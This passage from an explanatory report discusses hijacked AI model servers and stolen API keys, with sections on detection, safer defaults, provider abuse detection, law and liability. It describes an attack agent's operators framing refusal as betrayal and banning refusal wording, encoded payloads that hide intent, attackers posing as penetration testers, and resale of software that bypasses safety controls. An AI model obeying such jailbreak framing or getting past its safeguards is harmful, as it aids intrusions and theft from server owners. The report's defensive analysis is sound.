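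Even these attacks left traces. In one case linked to ARTEX, someone used a compromised account to list keys and passwords across a company's cloud services, collected more credentials, changed firewall rules and ran scripts on several machines. An administrator might routinely do any one of these things, and only the combination revealed the attack. A cryptocurrency miner is easier to detect because it keeps the processor busy and has to contact a mining pool.

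Software can react faster than staff, so owners need to decide beforehand what it may do without approval. Blocking a connection to a mining pool does almost no harm if the alarm is false, but disabling an administrator's account could stop the whole business, so the company may want a person to confirm it.

An owner who finds a miner needs to delete it, repair the flaw that let the agent in, and replace any keys stored on the server, since a thief may already be using them elsewhere.

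### Safer defaults

Software makers can protect people who will never read security advice. Ollama's default setting partly protects them already, but an owner who changes it gets a server with no password check. A safer version could create a random key when the setting is changed and refuse outside requests without it, so that owners would have to choose deliberately to leave a model open to outsiders.

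In March 2025, the designers of the Model Context Protocol added a standard way to require a login, but they left it optional. Version 1.5 of Langflow, released the same year, began requiring a key for most requests from other programs. TrendAI's experience with its decoys suggests that such changes may help.

Makers hesitate to require a key by default because any program that connects without one would stop working after the update, and its users would complain. People also install model software to try it quickly, and may choose a rival product that takes less setup. Even a well-designed default reaches only new and updated installations, so it won't protect a server that nobody has updated since 2024.

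The six agencies' guidance has a section on being "secure by default", but it is mostly about having agents stop and ask a human when they are uncertain. An appendix calls for strong authentication and safe defaults but does not discuss the problem of model servers that accept requests from anyone.

### What model providers can and cannot reach

A commercial model may refuse to plan a break-in, and the Skynet agent's operators clearly expected this. Markovic reports that their instructions presented refusal as a betrayal and barred the model from using words typical of refusals in its code replies. This effort suggests that refusals hinder attackers. No real model received the instructions, so it is unclear whether they would have prevented refusals.

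A model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful. According to Markovic, the miner script reached Symantec's decoy in encoded form, and nothing in the request indicated what the command would do. A model might decode the script before discovering what it was. A thief can also send the same request as a penetration tester, whom a system's owner has hired to attack it and find weaknesses, and the model usually can't check which one sent it. Two of the three operators that Zenity Labs caught on its decoys were running Strix and HexStrike AI, which are penetration testing tools.

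Refusals are more useful when combined with abuse detection. If a model refuses nine requests in ten, an agent that pays nothing for its attempts can keep trying until one succeeds, but dozens of refused requests from a shop's account are a strong sign that something is wrong. Unlike any single customer, the provider can also compare accounts. If the same instructions arrive through five customers' keys, the provider can block those instructions for everyone.

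The provider can then cancel the stolen key or suspend the account. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking* describes criminal resellers who use several accounts so that their service continues if they lose one. A ban therefore does little to disrupt an organised group. It could disrupt the Skynet agent more if it had found only one good model.

Once somebody has downloaded a model to run on their own server, its developer doesn't see the requests sent to it, has no account to close and can't recall the file. The developer may have trained the model to refuse to help with some attacks, but people can undo that training or choose a model without it. The owner of an exposed Ollama server is usually the only person who can both see the misuse and stop it.

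### Criminal law and the Microsoft case

Breaking into a server, copying its passwords and installing a miner are crimes in most countries. It is less clear whether using a model that its owner left open is also a crime. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by knowingly gaining unauthorised access to a program or data, even if no password protected it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also prohibits access "without authorization", but in a 2022 case about LinkedIn profiles, a federal appeals court doubted that this covers web pages open to everyone.

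An endpoint without a login looks technically similar to a public LinkedIn profile. But LinkedIn's users had published their profiles for others to read, while the owner of a forgotten model never invited anyone to use it and pays for every answer. A court could well treat using the model as unauthorised. The break-ins that followed would still be easier to prosecute.

Companies can also sue. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a civil case in a federal court in Virginia against ten people it could not yet name, and the case became public in January 2025. Microsoft accused them of using API keys stolen from its customers to access its Azure OpenAI service, and of selling that access with software for bypassing the service's safety controls. Users had created harmful images with the service, including deepfakes. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and in February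 the company named four defendants, who were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's lawsuit disrupted the operation, although GBHackers (2025) goes further and writes that Microsoft "dismantled" it. The lawsuit also showed that a company can act before it knows who the criminals are. But the defendants lived in four places, some beyond the practical reach of an American court, and other people continued the trade. By December 2025, the campaign that Pillar Security calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar was selling access to hijacked endpoints.

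A similar suit against the Skynet agent's operators would need initial evidence. Microsoft had its own records of which keys the group used and what for, but Symantec has only two requests, from addresses that may belong to other victims. The owner of a hijacked home computer would probably have no records, and losing $28 of electricity would give them little reason to hire a lawyer.

### Who bears the bill

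The Hacker News notes that the legitimate owner of a stolen key normally pays the charges run up with it. Cloud contracts commonly make customers responsible for whatever happens under their accounts. Providers sometimes cancel fraudulent charges, but often as a favour the customer has to request.

US law limits a payment cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud. A business whose API key leaks has no comparable protection and could owe $50,000 within hours.

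Providers can fairly reply that they didn't lose the key. The customer decides where to store it and who may use it, and would have less reason to be careful if the provider covered the loss. A dishonest customer might also run a large job and then report a theft, which the provider would find hard to disprove if thieves' requests looked like ordinary ones.

The provider controls the price, how fast charges can accumulate and whether a cap stops them. It also earns revenue from the stolen tokens unless it cancels the charges. The case for making the provider pay is strongest when a customer set a limit and the system let spending exceed it. A customer who refused to set a limit, or ignored a warning for a week, has a much weaker claim.

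A rule like this would make customers liable up to the limit they chose and providers liable for the rest. Providers would then have a financial reason to make caps work within minutes instead of hours. The rule would not help people who run their own models, because there is no one but the thief to hold liable for their losses.
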